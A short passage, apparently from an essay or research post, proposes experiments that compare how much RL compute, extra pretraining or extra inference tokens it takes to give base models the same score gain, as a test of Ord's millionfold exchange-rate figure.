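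The same runs could test Ord's exchange rates between RL, pretraining and inference, using plots with numbered axes. For each base model, the researchers would record how much RL compute, how much extra pretraining or how many extra tokens at inference it takes to raise the score by the same amount. If stronger base models need less RL compute for the same gain, the millionfold figure will not hold for them.
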